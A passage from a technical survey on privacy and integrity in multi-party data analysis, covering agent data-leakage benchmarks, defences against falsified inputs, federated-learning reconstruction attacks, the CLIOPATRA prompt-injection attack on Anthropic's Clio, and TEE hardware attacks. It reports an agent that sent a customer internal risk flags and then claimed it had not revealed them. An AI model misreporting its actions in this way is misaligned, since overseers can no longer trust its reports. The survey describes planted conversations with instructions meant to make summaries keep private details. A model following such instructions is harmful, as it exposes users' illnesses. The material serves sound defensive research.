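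In the baseline, each agent reasoned step by step before answering but did not know which combinations were sensitive. The first defence, theory of mind, gave each agent a list of sensitive combinations and its own query history, and told it to estimate what the questioner already knew. The agent then blocked answers that would help complete one of those combinations. In the second defence, collaborative consensus, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers and voted on each new question. A single vote against a question blocked it.

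| Defending model | Method | Secrets protected | Harmless tasks completed | Both in a matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
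| | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

Theory of mind protected many more secrets but made Qwen and Gemini refuse more harmless requests. Consensus avoided most of those extra refusals. Even in the best case, Gemini with consensus, 38% of the pairs ended with a leaked secret, a failed harmless task, or both. GPT-5, the strongest model, did about as well with a simpler method. Given only the list of sensitive combinations and its query history, it protected 92.1% of secrets and completed 64.0% of harmless tasks.

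Both defences are hard to transfer to the three hospitals. Somebody has to list the sensitive combinations in advance, and the list will omit any that nobody thought of. Consensus also requires the agents to show one another what they were asked and what they answered. That is acceptable inside one company, but hospital B may not want C to see its answers to A.

### What agents write to one another

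In those experiments, somebody was trying to learn a secret. Agents also leak private data when nobody is seeking it, and checking the final answer will often miss the leak. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation.

To measure how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only 3. Any other field that appeared in a message, shared memory or the final output counted as a leak. Five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) attempted each scenario, both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

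With two agents, 68.8% of runs leaked in messages between the agents, 46.7% in shared memory and 27.2% in the final output. A single agent leaked in its final output more often, in 43.2% of runs, though El Yagoubi and colleagues note that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain part of the difference. Messages leaked more than outputs for every model, but the rates varied widely, from 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for outputs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% and 47.5% with Mistral Large.

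In 41.7% of all two-agent runs, something leaked internally but the final output was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses, but that understates their result. Only 68.9% of the runs leaked, so such an audit would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak.

Leak rates were high even in the half of the scenarios that contained no attack, where 69.3% of runs leaked in messages and 26.6% in the final output. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, messages leaked in only 28–35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but the 69.3% figure already excludes them. The smaller test must have differed in some other way, so the rate probably depends heavily on the tasks and the set-up.

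A leak in this benchmark means that an agent shared more than the task required, perhaps with another agent of the same organisation, so it is not necessarily a breach. El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as a failure of data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than necessary, and as an added risk if an attacker later gets into the system. Between hospitals, there is little difference between a leak and a breach. If A's agent includes a patient's record in a message to B's agent, the record has left hospital A and may remain in B's logs or memory. However, the experiment did not place the two agents in different organisations, and agents might be more careful if they knew that the recipient was an outsider.

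The study has other limits. Its scenarios were all in English, its models are now old, and it relied on a language model to detect 82% of the leaks, because agents usually paraphrased the private data instead of copying it. A human expert agreed with the automatic verdict in 94 of 100 sampled leaks.

Filtering only the final output does not stop internal leaks. In a separate set of benign scenarios, an output filter reduced final-output leaks from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a prototype that removed unneeded private fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents needed to share the data.

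### When the right data reach the wrong agent

Removing a field everywhere is too crude if one recipient needs it and another must not have it. A drug-safety agent may need a diagnosis that a billing agent has no reason to see. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tracked one protected value in each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios to see which agents received it. The study ran the same tasks with two agents and with larger groups of up to ten, using Qwen3-32B.

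The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the value reached at least one added agent in 34–39% of scenarios when seven agents formed a star around a coordinator, and in 50–52% when they formed a hierarchy. The figure for two agents is 0% by definition, because there are no added agents. The experiment treated every added agent as unauthorised, whereas a real organisation would presumably authorise some of them.

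The rates depended heavily on the model and the agent framework. In the larger groups, the value reached an added agent in 9–12% of scenarios with Gemini 3.7 Flash and in 57–66% with GPT-5-mini. In another comparison, with the same tasks and model, overall leakage ranged from 0.29% with Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.38% with AutoGen. So a hospital can't estimate its risk from the number of agents it runs, or from a test on a different framework.

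To control who receives what, Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that works in three steps:

1. It detects private values in what an agent is about to send or store.
2. It checks whether the recipient may have them.
3. If not, it encrypts identifiers in their original format, replaces names with pseudonyms, and rewrites or removes descriptive details such as a diagnosis.

On 405 scenarios not used for tuning, RECONS let through 29.25% of the values that should have been hidden. Removing every detected value let through about as many, 28.3%, but it preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. The figures for permitted disclosures are rough because all of those disclosures came from just 10 scenarios.

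Checking the recipient helped less than the comparison suggests. When Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced this check with a fixed list of permitted fields, 29.81% of the protected values got through, only slightly more than before, and all the permitted disclosures survived. So most of the advantage over blanket removal came from having a list of permissions at all. The recipient check also works only where the system knows the recipient, as it did for messages between agents and reads from shared memory, but not for logs or tool calls.

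Detection was the larger problem, since the detector had missed 95.5% of the protected values that got through. Unlike account numbers, descriptive values such as a legal strategy or a medical complaint have no recognisable format, and more than half of them got through.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for the kind of leak that Patil and colleagues had demonstrated. They examined 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither agent had the protected value, to see whether the two could work it out together. A language model flagged 503 pairs, but manual checks confirmed none of them. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Patil and colleagues had deliberately split each secret between tables that shared customer numbers, while the AgentLeak scenarios weren't designed that way. The earlier experiment is the closer match for organisations that hold linked records about the same people.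 Neither experiment shows how often real data can be combined in this way.

### Twelve ordinary tasks

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents in more realistic conditions, with email, calendars, databases and other working tools. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the results for 12 routine tasks, none of which involved an attempt to hijack the agent. In the task most like a multi-party analysis, the agent had to pass a customer's request to two outside partners. One partner was allowed to see the customer's contract and payment status but not the name, while the other needed the name and address for a delivery but was not allowed to see the contract terms.

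Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models 10 times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. Another language model played the user and graded the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. The criteria for safe data handling were separate from those for doing the job correctly. An agent that never sent an email got no credit for sending a safe one.

On average, the models met 80–100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, task set and institute, but only 15.0–58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. In one task, a simulated customer pressed the agent for the names and prices of a company's suppliers. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model met all the safety criteria in the same task, so the leak was avoidable.

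The institutes often obtained different results for the same model and tasks. On Singapore's tasks, the safest model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment but 35.0% in Korea's. The simulated users sometimes invented information or began to act like assistants, and people checked only a 10% sample of the runs. The percentages are therefore less reliable than both institutes' observation that agents can finish a job correctly but mishandle data along the way.

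An agent's own account of what it did is not enough to establish that nothing leaked. While handling one refund request, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing the flags, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent sent. For the hospitals, this would mean checking the messages and tool calls themselves, since a check of the agent's final report alone would have missed this leak.

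## What can a malicious data holder do through its data?

A data holder can follow the protocol exactly and still cheat by choosing what data to put in. Even malicious-secure MPC permits this. The holder may want to distort the result, for example to make a drug look safer than it is, or it may want to learn about the other holders' data. A defence against distortion may do nothing to protect the other holders' data.

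### Distorting an average

Suppose ten data holders each report one number and compute the mean. Nine report 50 and the tenth reports 1,000, so the mean is (9 × 50 + 1,000) / 10 = 145. The tenth holder could make the mean as high as it likes by reporting a larger number.

One remedy is to limit the values anyone may enter. If every number must lie between 0 and 100, the tenth holder can raise the mean to at most 55. In general, if the permitted range has width R, one of n holders can move the mean by no more than R/n.

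When the inputs are secret, each holder can attach a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that its number lies within the limits. The holder first publishes a commitment, which fixes the number but hides it. If the limits are 0 and 100, it then commits to seven binary digits that make up the number and proves that each is 0 or 1, so the number must lie between 0 and 127. It does the same for 100 minus the number. Both can lie between 0 and 127 only if the number lies between 0 and 100. The proof must be tied to the value that enters the calculation, or the holder could prove that 50 is within the limits and submit 1,000.

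The allowed range must include the largest value an honest party could report. If the three hospitals allow counts from 0 to 200, hospital B can still enter 200 instead of its true count of 45 and raise the total from 245 to 400.

Another remedy is robust aggregation, which replaces the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far. In the example with ten holders, the median stays at 50 whether the tenth reports 1,000 or a million. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 50.

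The breakdown point measures this resistance as the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. With ten inputs, the attacker needs one to do this to the mean and five to do it to the median. If four holders falsely report 1,000 and the other six report 50, the two middle values are both 50, and so is the median. A fifth false report of 1,000 makes one of the middle values 1,000 and raises the median to 525.

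A plausible false value can get past both defences. Suppose the nine honest holders report 46, 47 and so on up to 54, and the tenth holder's true value is 50. If the tenth holder reports 54 instead, the number is well inside the permitted range and matches an honest report. The mean rises from 50 to 50.4 and the median from 50 to 50.5, so the median does slightly worse here. The breakdown point is only the smallest fraction of false reports that lets an attacker do unlimited damage. Below it, the possible damage depends on how much the honest values differ.

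Robust aggregation can also penalise honest participants, since a large hospital with an unusually high but true count looks the same as one that is cheating. It also needs enough participants to limit the effect of a single false entry. With our three hospitals, the median count is 80, but it rises to 120 if B enters 450. A median also doesn't give the hospitals the total they want.

### Why privacy makes bad data harder to find

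Calculating a median or dropping outliers requires comparing the inputs, which the masked sum prevents. With the masks used earlier, B's message to the coordinator was 445. If B enters 450 instead of 45, its message becomes 850. The coordinator cannot tell that anything is wrong, because every three-digit number is equally likely whichever value B enters.

In principle, the parties can compute the median inside MPC. But *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) points out that comparing encrypted values takes much more computation than adding them. Differential privacy can also make a false contribution easier to hide. If each holder adds noise before sending its data, the honest contributions become more spread out, and a false one stands out less.

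Many systems avoid the conflict by splitting the data between two servers that are assumed not to collude, or by using a trusted third party. Two recent designs for federated learning avoid it with only one server, which they assume is honest-but-curious.

### Filtering noisy contributions

Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, CafCor, protects each contribution with noise of limited size, so that the server can still see which contributions stand out. In each round, every participant computes a gradient, a long list of numbers describing a proposed change to the shared model. The participant then limits the gradient's magnitude and adds two kinds of noise. The first is generated from secret random seeds that each pair of participants shares, and it cancels in the sum, like the hospitals' masks. Each participant draws the second independently, so it remains in the sum.

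The server then combines the contributions as follows:

1. It gives every contribution the same weight and computes the average.
2. It finds the direction in which the contributions differ most.
3. It reduces the weight of each contribution according to how far it lies from the average in that direction.
4. It repeats this until little enough weight is left, and returns the average from the round in which the contributions differed least.

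The algorithm needs an upper limit f on the number of malicious participants, and f must be less than half of the total n. Let x̂ be the server's result, x̄ the average of the honest contributions, and λ the variance of the honest contributions in the direction where they differ most. Then

‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ κλ, where κ = 6f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

With 100 participants, κ is 0.84 if 10 are malicious, 36 if 40 are, and about 3,750 if 49 are. The guarantee formally holds for any malicious minority, but it gives little protection when that minority is close to half. For the median and trimmed mean, the corresponding bound can be d times as large, where d is the number of values in the model (431,080 in the experiments). The factor λ also shows why plausible lies remain possible, since a malicious participant can move the result further when the honest participants differ more.

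Allouah and colleagues also calculate how much error privacy adds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error due to noise grows as d/(n²ε²) if a trusted server adds the noise, and as d/(nε²) if each participant adds enough noise to protect its own data. CafCor's error grows as (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), even if all the malicious participants reveal their shared seeds to the server. With 100 participants, five of them malicious (n = 100, f = 5), CafCor's error is 6 times the error with a trusted server, while the error when participants protect their own data is 100 times as large. Differences between the honest participants' data cause a further error that longer training doesn't remove.

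In tests with 100 participants on two standard sets of small images, CafCor with five attackers reached 83% and 72% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers also colluded with the server, accuracy fell by 8% on the first set and hardly changed on the second. But these tests used ε between 26.4 and 39.6. Even the lowest value allows one participant's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 290 billion, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. The tests show that the filter works, but they don't show that it would still work with enough noise to protect a hospital.

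### Proving that a contribution deserves its weight

VFEFL, a system by Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, keeps the individual models encrypted and makes each participant prove that it has weighted its own model correctly. The server holds a small set of clean data and trains a baseline model W₀ on it. Participant i trains its model Wᵢ and gives it the weight

yᵢ = max(0, ⟨Wᵢ, W₀⟩ / ⟨Wᵢ, Wᵢ⟩),

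where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two models value by value and adds the results. A model pointing away from the baseline gets a weight of zero. Exaggeration gains nothing either. If a participant multiplies its whole model by 10, its weight falls to a tenth and the weighted model stays the same. No weighted model can be longer than the baseline.

Each participant encrypts its model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the model's weight in the sum from that same encrypted model. The scheme uses functional encryption, so the decryption key reveals only the weighted sum. Each participant supplies part of this key, with another proof that the part is well formed. If a proof fails, the server can identify the sender and request a replacement. This overcomes a limitation of range proofs, which can check each number in a model separately but not whether the model as a whole points in a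 harmful direction.

As with any published sum, privacy requires at least two honest participants. The server also learns every weight, which reveals roughly how closely each model agrees with the baseline. Cai and colleagues report that their prototype withstood several kinds of poisoning attack.

The main difficulty for hospitals would be the coordinator's clean data. If the coordinator had a reliable, representative set of cases of a rare drug reaction, it would need the other hospitals much less. If its set is unrepresentative, the rule gives less weight to honest hospitals whose patients differ from those in the set. A valid proof shows only that a participant weighted its model correctly, and a participant can do that even with a model trained on invented patients.

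### Checking data against known records

Checking whether data are true requires independent knowledge of at least some of them. DataRing, the system presented in *Sharing in a Trustless World* (Nguyen, Asghar and colleagues, 2021), is based on this idea. Its servers hold a small random sample of each participant's real records, which a regulator might have obtained in an audit, for instance. The participant does not know which records are in the sample, so anyone who falsifies a large part of the data is likely to alter some that the servers can check.

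Suppose the servers know 100 of a hospital's records. If the hospital replaces 10% of its data at random, the chance that it replaces none of those 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it replaces 1%, the chance is 37%.

DataRing performs this check on encrypted data in two phases. First, the servers draw a random sample of the participant's records, without the participant knowing which ones, and test whether the known records appear in it as often as they should. Later, they mix the real queries with test queries whose answers they can check. All queries are encrypted, so the participant cannot tell which are tests. This check goes further than having participants commit to their data at the start, which stops them from changing the data between queries but not from committing to false data.

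With 500,000 records, a participant must use at least 97.15% of its true data to have a 95% chance of passing the first phase. To have more than an 80% chance of passing the query phase, it must answer every query from its true data. Answering ten queries on 500,000 records took 90.63 seconds.

These results assume that the two servers are honest-but-curious, that neither the servers nor the participants collude, and that nearly all records are unique, as 97% of the rows in the test data were. They also assume that participants are honest about the size of their datasets, so they can't add invented records without removing real ones.

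The last assumption creates a problem for our hospitals. If each dataset contained only the patients who had the drug reaction, its size would be the number that B might falsify. So the dataset would have to cover all patients, with the reaction recorded as one of their attributes. But if B had 500,000 patients, it could turn 45 cases into 450 by altering 405 records, or 0.08%. The first phase tolerates changes to 2.85% of records, which is more than 14,000. DataRing is much better at catching a company that withholds or invents much of its data than at catching one that falsifies a rare event.

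### Choosing inputs to learn about others

Whether a holder can learn more about the others by entering a false input depends on what the parties compute. A false input doesn't help with a sum, because B can subtract its own number from the total whether or not that number is true. But if the hospitals compute only their highest count, B can enter 0 and learn the highest count among the others, which its true count might have hidden.

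List matching is more vulnerable. Suppose a clinic has a list of 300 patients, an employer has a list of staff, and a protocol shows them only the names on both lists. If the employer submits the names of all 20,000 people in town instead, it learns the clinic's full list of patients. A range proof would not help, because every name is real.

Limiting the lists' length reduces the damage, but the employer can still add the few names it is most curious about. Zhang and Zhao show that no protocol can fully solve this problem. Suppose the employer adds a patient who doesn't work there. A protocol that reveals the match tells the employer that this person is a patient, but one that hides it would give a wrong answer to an honest employer who submitted the same list because the person did work there. The protocol cannot treat the two employers differently, because their inputs are identical.

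The clinic can make the attack less profitable by adding decoys, though this reduces accuracy. In Zhang and Zhao's model, μ is the attacker's loss from acting on a false name divided by its gain from acting on a true one. A party with N names needs ⌊N/μ⌋ + 1 decoys to make the attack unprofitable. If μ is 5, the clinic adds 61 decoys to its 300 patients. Only 83.1% of the names the employer obtains are then real, just below the 83.3% it needs to break even.

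The decoys also produce false matches for honest partners. An employer with 300 staff drawn at random from the town would get about one. Zhang and Zhao had much larger populations in mind, in which such matches are rare. The defence also assumes that the attacker cares about false leads, but someone sending unwanted advertisements loses little by contacting the wrong person. A more direct remedy is to accept only names that come with evidence, such as an employment record signed by a tax office, but this requires an outside body that can vouch for every entry.

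### Planted conversations

Language models that summarise many people's texts give data holders another way to learn about others. For example, Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without staff reading individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the original version in *Clio*. Each user is in effect a small data holder. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* how one user could use false conversations to extract another user's illness from the summaries.

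Clio has four layers of protection. A small model describes each conversation and is told to leave out identifying details. The system then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups. A larger model writes a summary of each remaining group, and another model rates how private the summary is, from 1 to 5. Clio removes summaries rated 1 or 2.

The attacker knows a few facts about the target and plants conversations that resemble the one the target probably had, so that Clio groups them together. The planted text also contains instructions that lead the models to keep private details in the summary. Clio drops groups below a minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. The group then appears only if another conversation joins it, so its appearance suggests that the target's conversation is there.

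Annamalai and colleagues tested this on a local copy of Clio. They used 1,000 real conversations from a public collection and, as targets, 100 synthetic medical conversations, one at a time. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. Guessing from this information alone, the attacker named the right disease in 22% of cases.

| Models running Clio | Disease still in the first description | Right disease, guessing if necessary | Disease found, answering only when confident | Share of confident answers that were right |
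|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 39% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 51% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 65%", comes from Qwen, although Clio's prompts were written for Claude. Using a language model to search the summaries for less obvious clues raised the success rate with Claude from 34% to 39%, but both figures include guesses. The 17% figure is more informative because it covers cases in which the attacker could rely on the answer.

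The first layer failed because it often left in the disease, and the second because it counted planted conversations along with real ones. Härer's reporting system is less exposed to this attack because each site applies the minimum group size to its own records. Hospital B can't invent records to make a small group at hospital A look large enough. A minimum applied to the hospitals' combined records would be open to the same attack.

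Annamalai and colleagues gave the final layer, a rating model, 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave 57.7% the top rating, often because they contained no names and described common symptoms. Using a stronger model as the auditor made no difference. In a stealthier version of the attack, the summaries read like unremarkable research topics but still named the disease. At most 15% of them mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attacker's confident answers were still always right.

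A large number of other conversations protected most targets. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the confident attack worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even among 100,000, two of the 100 people would have had their illness exposed with certainty.

Differential privacy is a more principled defence, because its guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote all the other records. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, a similar system with this protection. At ε = 25, the share of confident answers that were right fell to between 15% and 51%, because the noise put unrelated diseases in some summaries. At ε = 50, the share returned to 100% with Qwen and was 65% with Claude. Both settings are far too weak for a meaningful formal guarantee, yet even weak settings made the summaries noticeably less useful.

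In reply to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and restrictions on access to Clio. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and commissioned an additional privacy audit. The auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who both plants conversations and reads the published summaries, as outside researchers or their acquaintances could.

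The pilot would have been harder to attack than the test system. Each study used about 250,000 conversations sampled from a fixed period, and Anthropic staff reviewed every group's output before sharing it. If a study samples one conversation in 100, an attacker has to plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation has only a 1% chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues respond that malicious users already send conversations in very large numbers, and that the stealthier summaries would look harmless to a reviewer. They measured how often those summaries contained personal details, but did not test whether a reviewer would notice something odd. The attack seems a small risk for a random user of a large service. It is a greater risk in a joint analysis with a few thousand records, where one hospital can supply a large share of the text and already knows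 something about the patient it is looking for.

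## What can a malicious venue do?

A data holder can falsify only its own data, but a venue handles everyone's data and runs the program that combines them. Suppose the three hospitals want an AI agent to compare their case notes on the drug reaction, and hospital A hosts the agent. A's administrators, or an intruder using their passwords, then have six powers:

| Power | Example | What suffers |
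|---|---|---|
| Reading memory | An administrator copies B's notes while the agent is working on them | Confidentiality |
| Changing the code or model | A swaps the agreed model for one that plays down severe reactions | Both |
| Altering inputs | A deletes ten of C's cases before the agent reads them | Correctness |
| Suppressing or inventing outputs | A withholds an unwelcome report, or writes one itself | Correctness |
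| Rerunning | A runs the agent many times and publishes the report it likes best | Correctness |
| Showing different results | A sends B and C different reports | Correctness |

A protection against one power may do nothing against another. B and C can discover that they have different reports by comparing them over a channel that A does not control, but this won't tell them that A has read their notes. Encrypting the agent's memory keeps A's administrators from reading the notes, but the administrators can still run the agent as often as they like. A language model's answers usually vary from run to run, so repeated runs give A more reports to choose from. If one run in ten produces a report that suits A, 22 runs give A a 90% chance of getting at least one. A can then publish that report, which is a genuine output of the agent, without anyone else seeing the rest.

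### The malicious host problem

Researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved between computers with their code and data. One might visit several airlines' servers to find the cheapest flight. But each server could read the offers the program had already collected, change them, or alter the program so that it chose that server's airline. This became known as the malicious host problem. It is difficult because the host executes every instruction in the program, including any meant to check on the host.

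Two proposals from 1998 resemble current ones. Sander and Tschudin, in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, proposed having the host run an encrypted function without understanding it, but their method worked only for a narrow class of functions. Vigna, in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, had each host commit to a log of its execution, so that a suspicious owner could rerun the program and compare the logs. This works less well with a language model, which may give a different answer when rerun even if nobody has cheated.

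Today's agents mostly stay on one rented machine, but the host has the same control over them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes the host is fully malicious and can replace models, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and pick which results to show. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise crypto tokens or authorise salary payments.

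### How a dishonest federated learning server recovers data

Federated learning provides the clearest evidence that a venue's deviations matter. The records never leave the participants, but the server chooses the model they train, which determines how much it can learn from the gradients they send back. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls it contrived to assume that a server trying to recover users' data would leave the model unchanged.

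Consider one neuron, which multiplies the values in a record x by weights w and adds a number b, called the bias:

y = w · x + b.

Let g be the rate at which the training error changes with y. The gradient is g · x for the weights and g for the bias, so dividing the first by the second gives x, the record itself. Suppose a patient's scaled age is 0.7, the scaled dose is 0.2, and g is 3. The participant sends 2.1 and 0.6 for the weights and 3 for the bias, and the server divides by 3 to get 0.7 and 0.2.

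Participants normally calculate one gradient for a whole batch of records. This adds up the individual records' gradients, so dividing gives only a mixture of the records. According to Fowl and colleagues, the best earlier attack recovered only 28% of a batch of 48 images, even by a generous measure.

Their own attack adds a small module to the model. All the neurons in the module measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but each has a different threshold. For example, one neuron responds to every image brighter than 0.3, and the next to every image brighter than 0.4. The server subtracts the second neuron's gradient from the first's, which leaves only the contribution of images between 0.3 and 0.4. If only one image falls in that range, the division returns an exact copy of it. The same kind of subtraction exposed one patient through two hospital totals. With 156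 thresholds, the server can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly.

Secure aggregation doesn't necessarily prevent this, because adding up the participants' gradients has much the same effect as using a larger batch. With enough thresholds, the server can still recover individual records, though it may not know whose they are.

### What later attacks changed

Fowl and colleagues say their module would be hard to spot by hand, because the server can shuffle the thresholds and add random neurons. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, disagree because many neurons in the module have identical weights. A program that looks for duplicates would still find them after shuffling.

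Boenisch and colleagues only rescale some of the model's weights, without changing its structure, so that a typical neuron responds to just one record in a batch. The server then reads that record from the neuron's gradient. In batches of 100, this recovered without errors more than 50% of the images in one test and more than 65% of the film reviews in another. The server needs only a small sample of similar data to set the weights.

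It can also send the altered model to one chosen participant for a single round, while the others train a normal model. Boenisch and colleagues describe a related attack by other researchers, in which the server sends participants different models to defeat secure aggregation and isolate one participant's gradient. In principle, if the server sends models that produce zero gradients to A and C, the sum of all three gradients is B's gradient. The consistency check in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol would not detect this, because participants compare lists of who is still connected, not the models they received. They could also compare fingerprints of the models, but this would not expose an altered model sent to everyone.

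Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, show how the server can find out whether a participant holds one particular record. In their example, the police have a photo of a kidnapping victim and ask a phone manufacturer whose phone contains it. The manufacturer hides a detector in the model that it sends to its customers for training:

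output = max(0, δ − Σ |aₘ − ηₘ|).

The values aₘ are what the model calculates from a photo on the phone, the ηₘ are what it would calculate from the victim's photo, and δ is a very small number. The output is zero unless the two sets of values almost match. When the output is zero, training doesn't change the detector's parameters, so a change in δ shows that the victim's photo is on the phone.

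This attack takes a single round and works even if participants train for several steps and return only the finished model. A detector with at least four values made no mistakes in the reported experiments, which used up to 8,192 images per participant. On three of the four datasets, a detector with only one value gave false alarms in about 90% of the cases where the image was absent. A few false alarms in preliminary tests led Pichler and colleagues to discover duplicate images in two widely used datasets.

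A hospital's patients face the same risk. If all the records in the training data belong to people who had the drug reaction, anyone who knows what a patient's record looks like can test whether that patient had it. The server needs to know how the participants train, but it usually does because it provides the software. As one remedy, each participant can limit the size of its gradient and add noise before sending it. The resulting privacy guarantee holds whatever model the server sends, though the noise makes training less accurate.

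### Doing without a single venue

With malicious-secure MPC, no single venue can read the data or change the program. Each hospital still has to trust its own servers, and the number of parties that collude must stay within the protocol's limit. If all three hospitals rent their servers from the same cloud company, that company holds all three shares of A's count and can add them up to recover it.

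MPC is also poorly suited to comparing free-text notes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system in which a fairly small language model takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of one).

Flexroom, the virtual clean room by Khambhati and colleagues, avoids that overhead by using MPC only to control the parties' shared cloud identity. Because the MPC is secure against malicious parties, hospital A alone could not use the identity to change the analysis or export B's notes. The details of instructions sent under that identity can also stay secret from every party. But the cloud runs the analysis as ordinary computation, so the hospitals still have to trust the cloud company unless they add protection against it. Flexroom is most useful when the hospitals distrust one another more than they distrust the cloud company.

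### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program partly by encrypting its memory. Before hospital B sends any notes to a TEE at hospital A, it checks the program by remote attestation:

1. B sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program in the TEE. It signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key that is protected by the hardware.
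3. B checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the hash matches the program the hospitals agreed on, and that the nonce is the one it sent. The nonce prevents A from reusing an old attestation.
4. B sends its notes over an encrypted connection that ends inside the program.

If the hardware works as intended, A's administrators cannot read the notes or replace the program. They can still switch the machine off, withhold the output or, unless the program prevents it, run the analysis again. The hospitals must also examine the program beforehand, because attestation only proves that it is the one they chose. Complete attestation requires access to all the code, which is a problem if the software or the model is proprietary, as Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*.

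An operator who cannot read the memory may still learn something from the program's observable behavior, known as a side channel. For example, a model takes longer to write a longer answer, so the delay may reveal how many matching cases it found. Duddu and He therefore make their model produce a fixed number of tokens every time. They also hide which documents a question concerns by having the program scan every record for every question. With ordinary retrieval, someone who saw only which records the program opened could pick a relevant one 63% of the time. Scanning every record reduced this to 5%, but it takes longer as the database grows.

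A host can also attack the hardware physically. In autumn 2025, researchers published three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which the attacker inserts a cheap circuit board between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys by exploiting the fact that the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Somebody with such a key can sign an attestation for a program running outside a TEE, and hospital B's check will succeed. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside the threat models for these products.

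That exclusion is reasonable for an attacker who has only broken in over the internet, but much less reasonable when the attacker is the venue, since hospital A owns the machines and can open them whenever it likes. A locked cloud data centre with strict access rules offers more protection, but an ordinary attestation does not prove where a machine is. The hospitals would need separate evidence of its location, and they would have to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians.

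Systems built on TEEs often exclude the same attacks. One example is *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which puts an agent, its model and its tools into separate protected virtual machines on one device. Each component's owner checks the attestation before sending anything confidential, and the components check one another before they communicate. A dishonest tool supplier therefore cannot read the model's memory. But its threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks. The researchers also had to use a prototype because the hardware they designed for was not yet on sale.

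### Proving what an agent did

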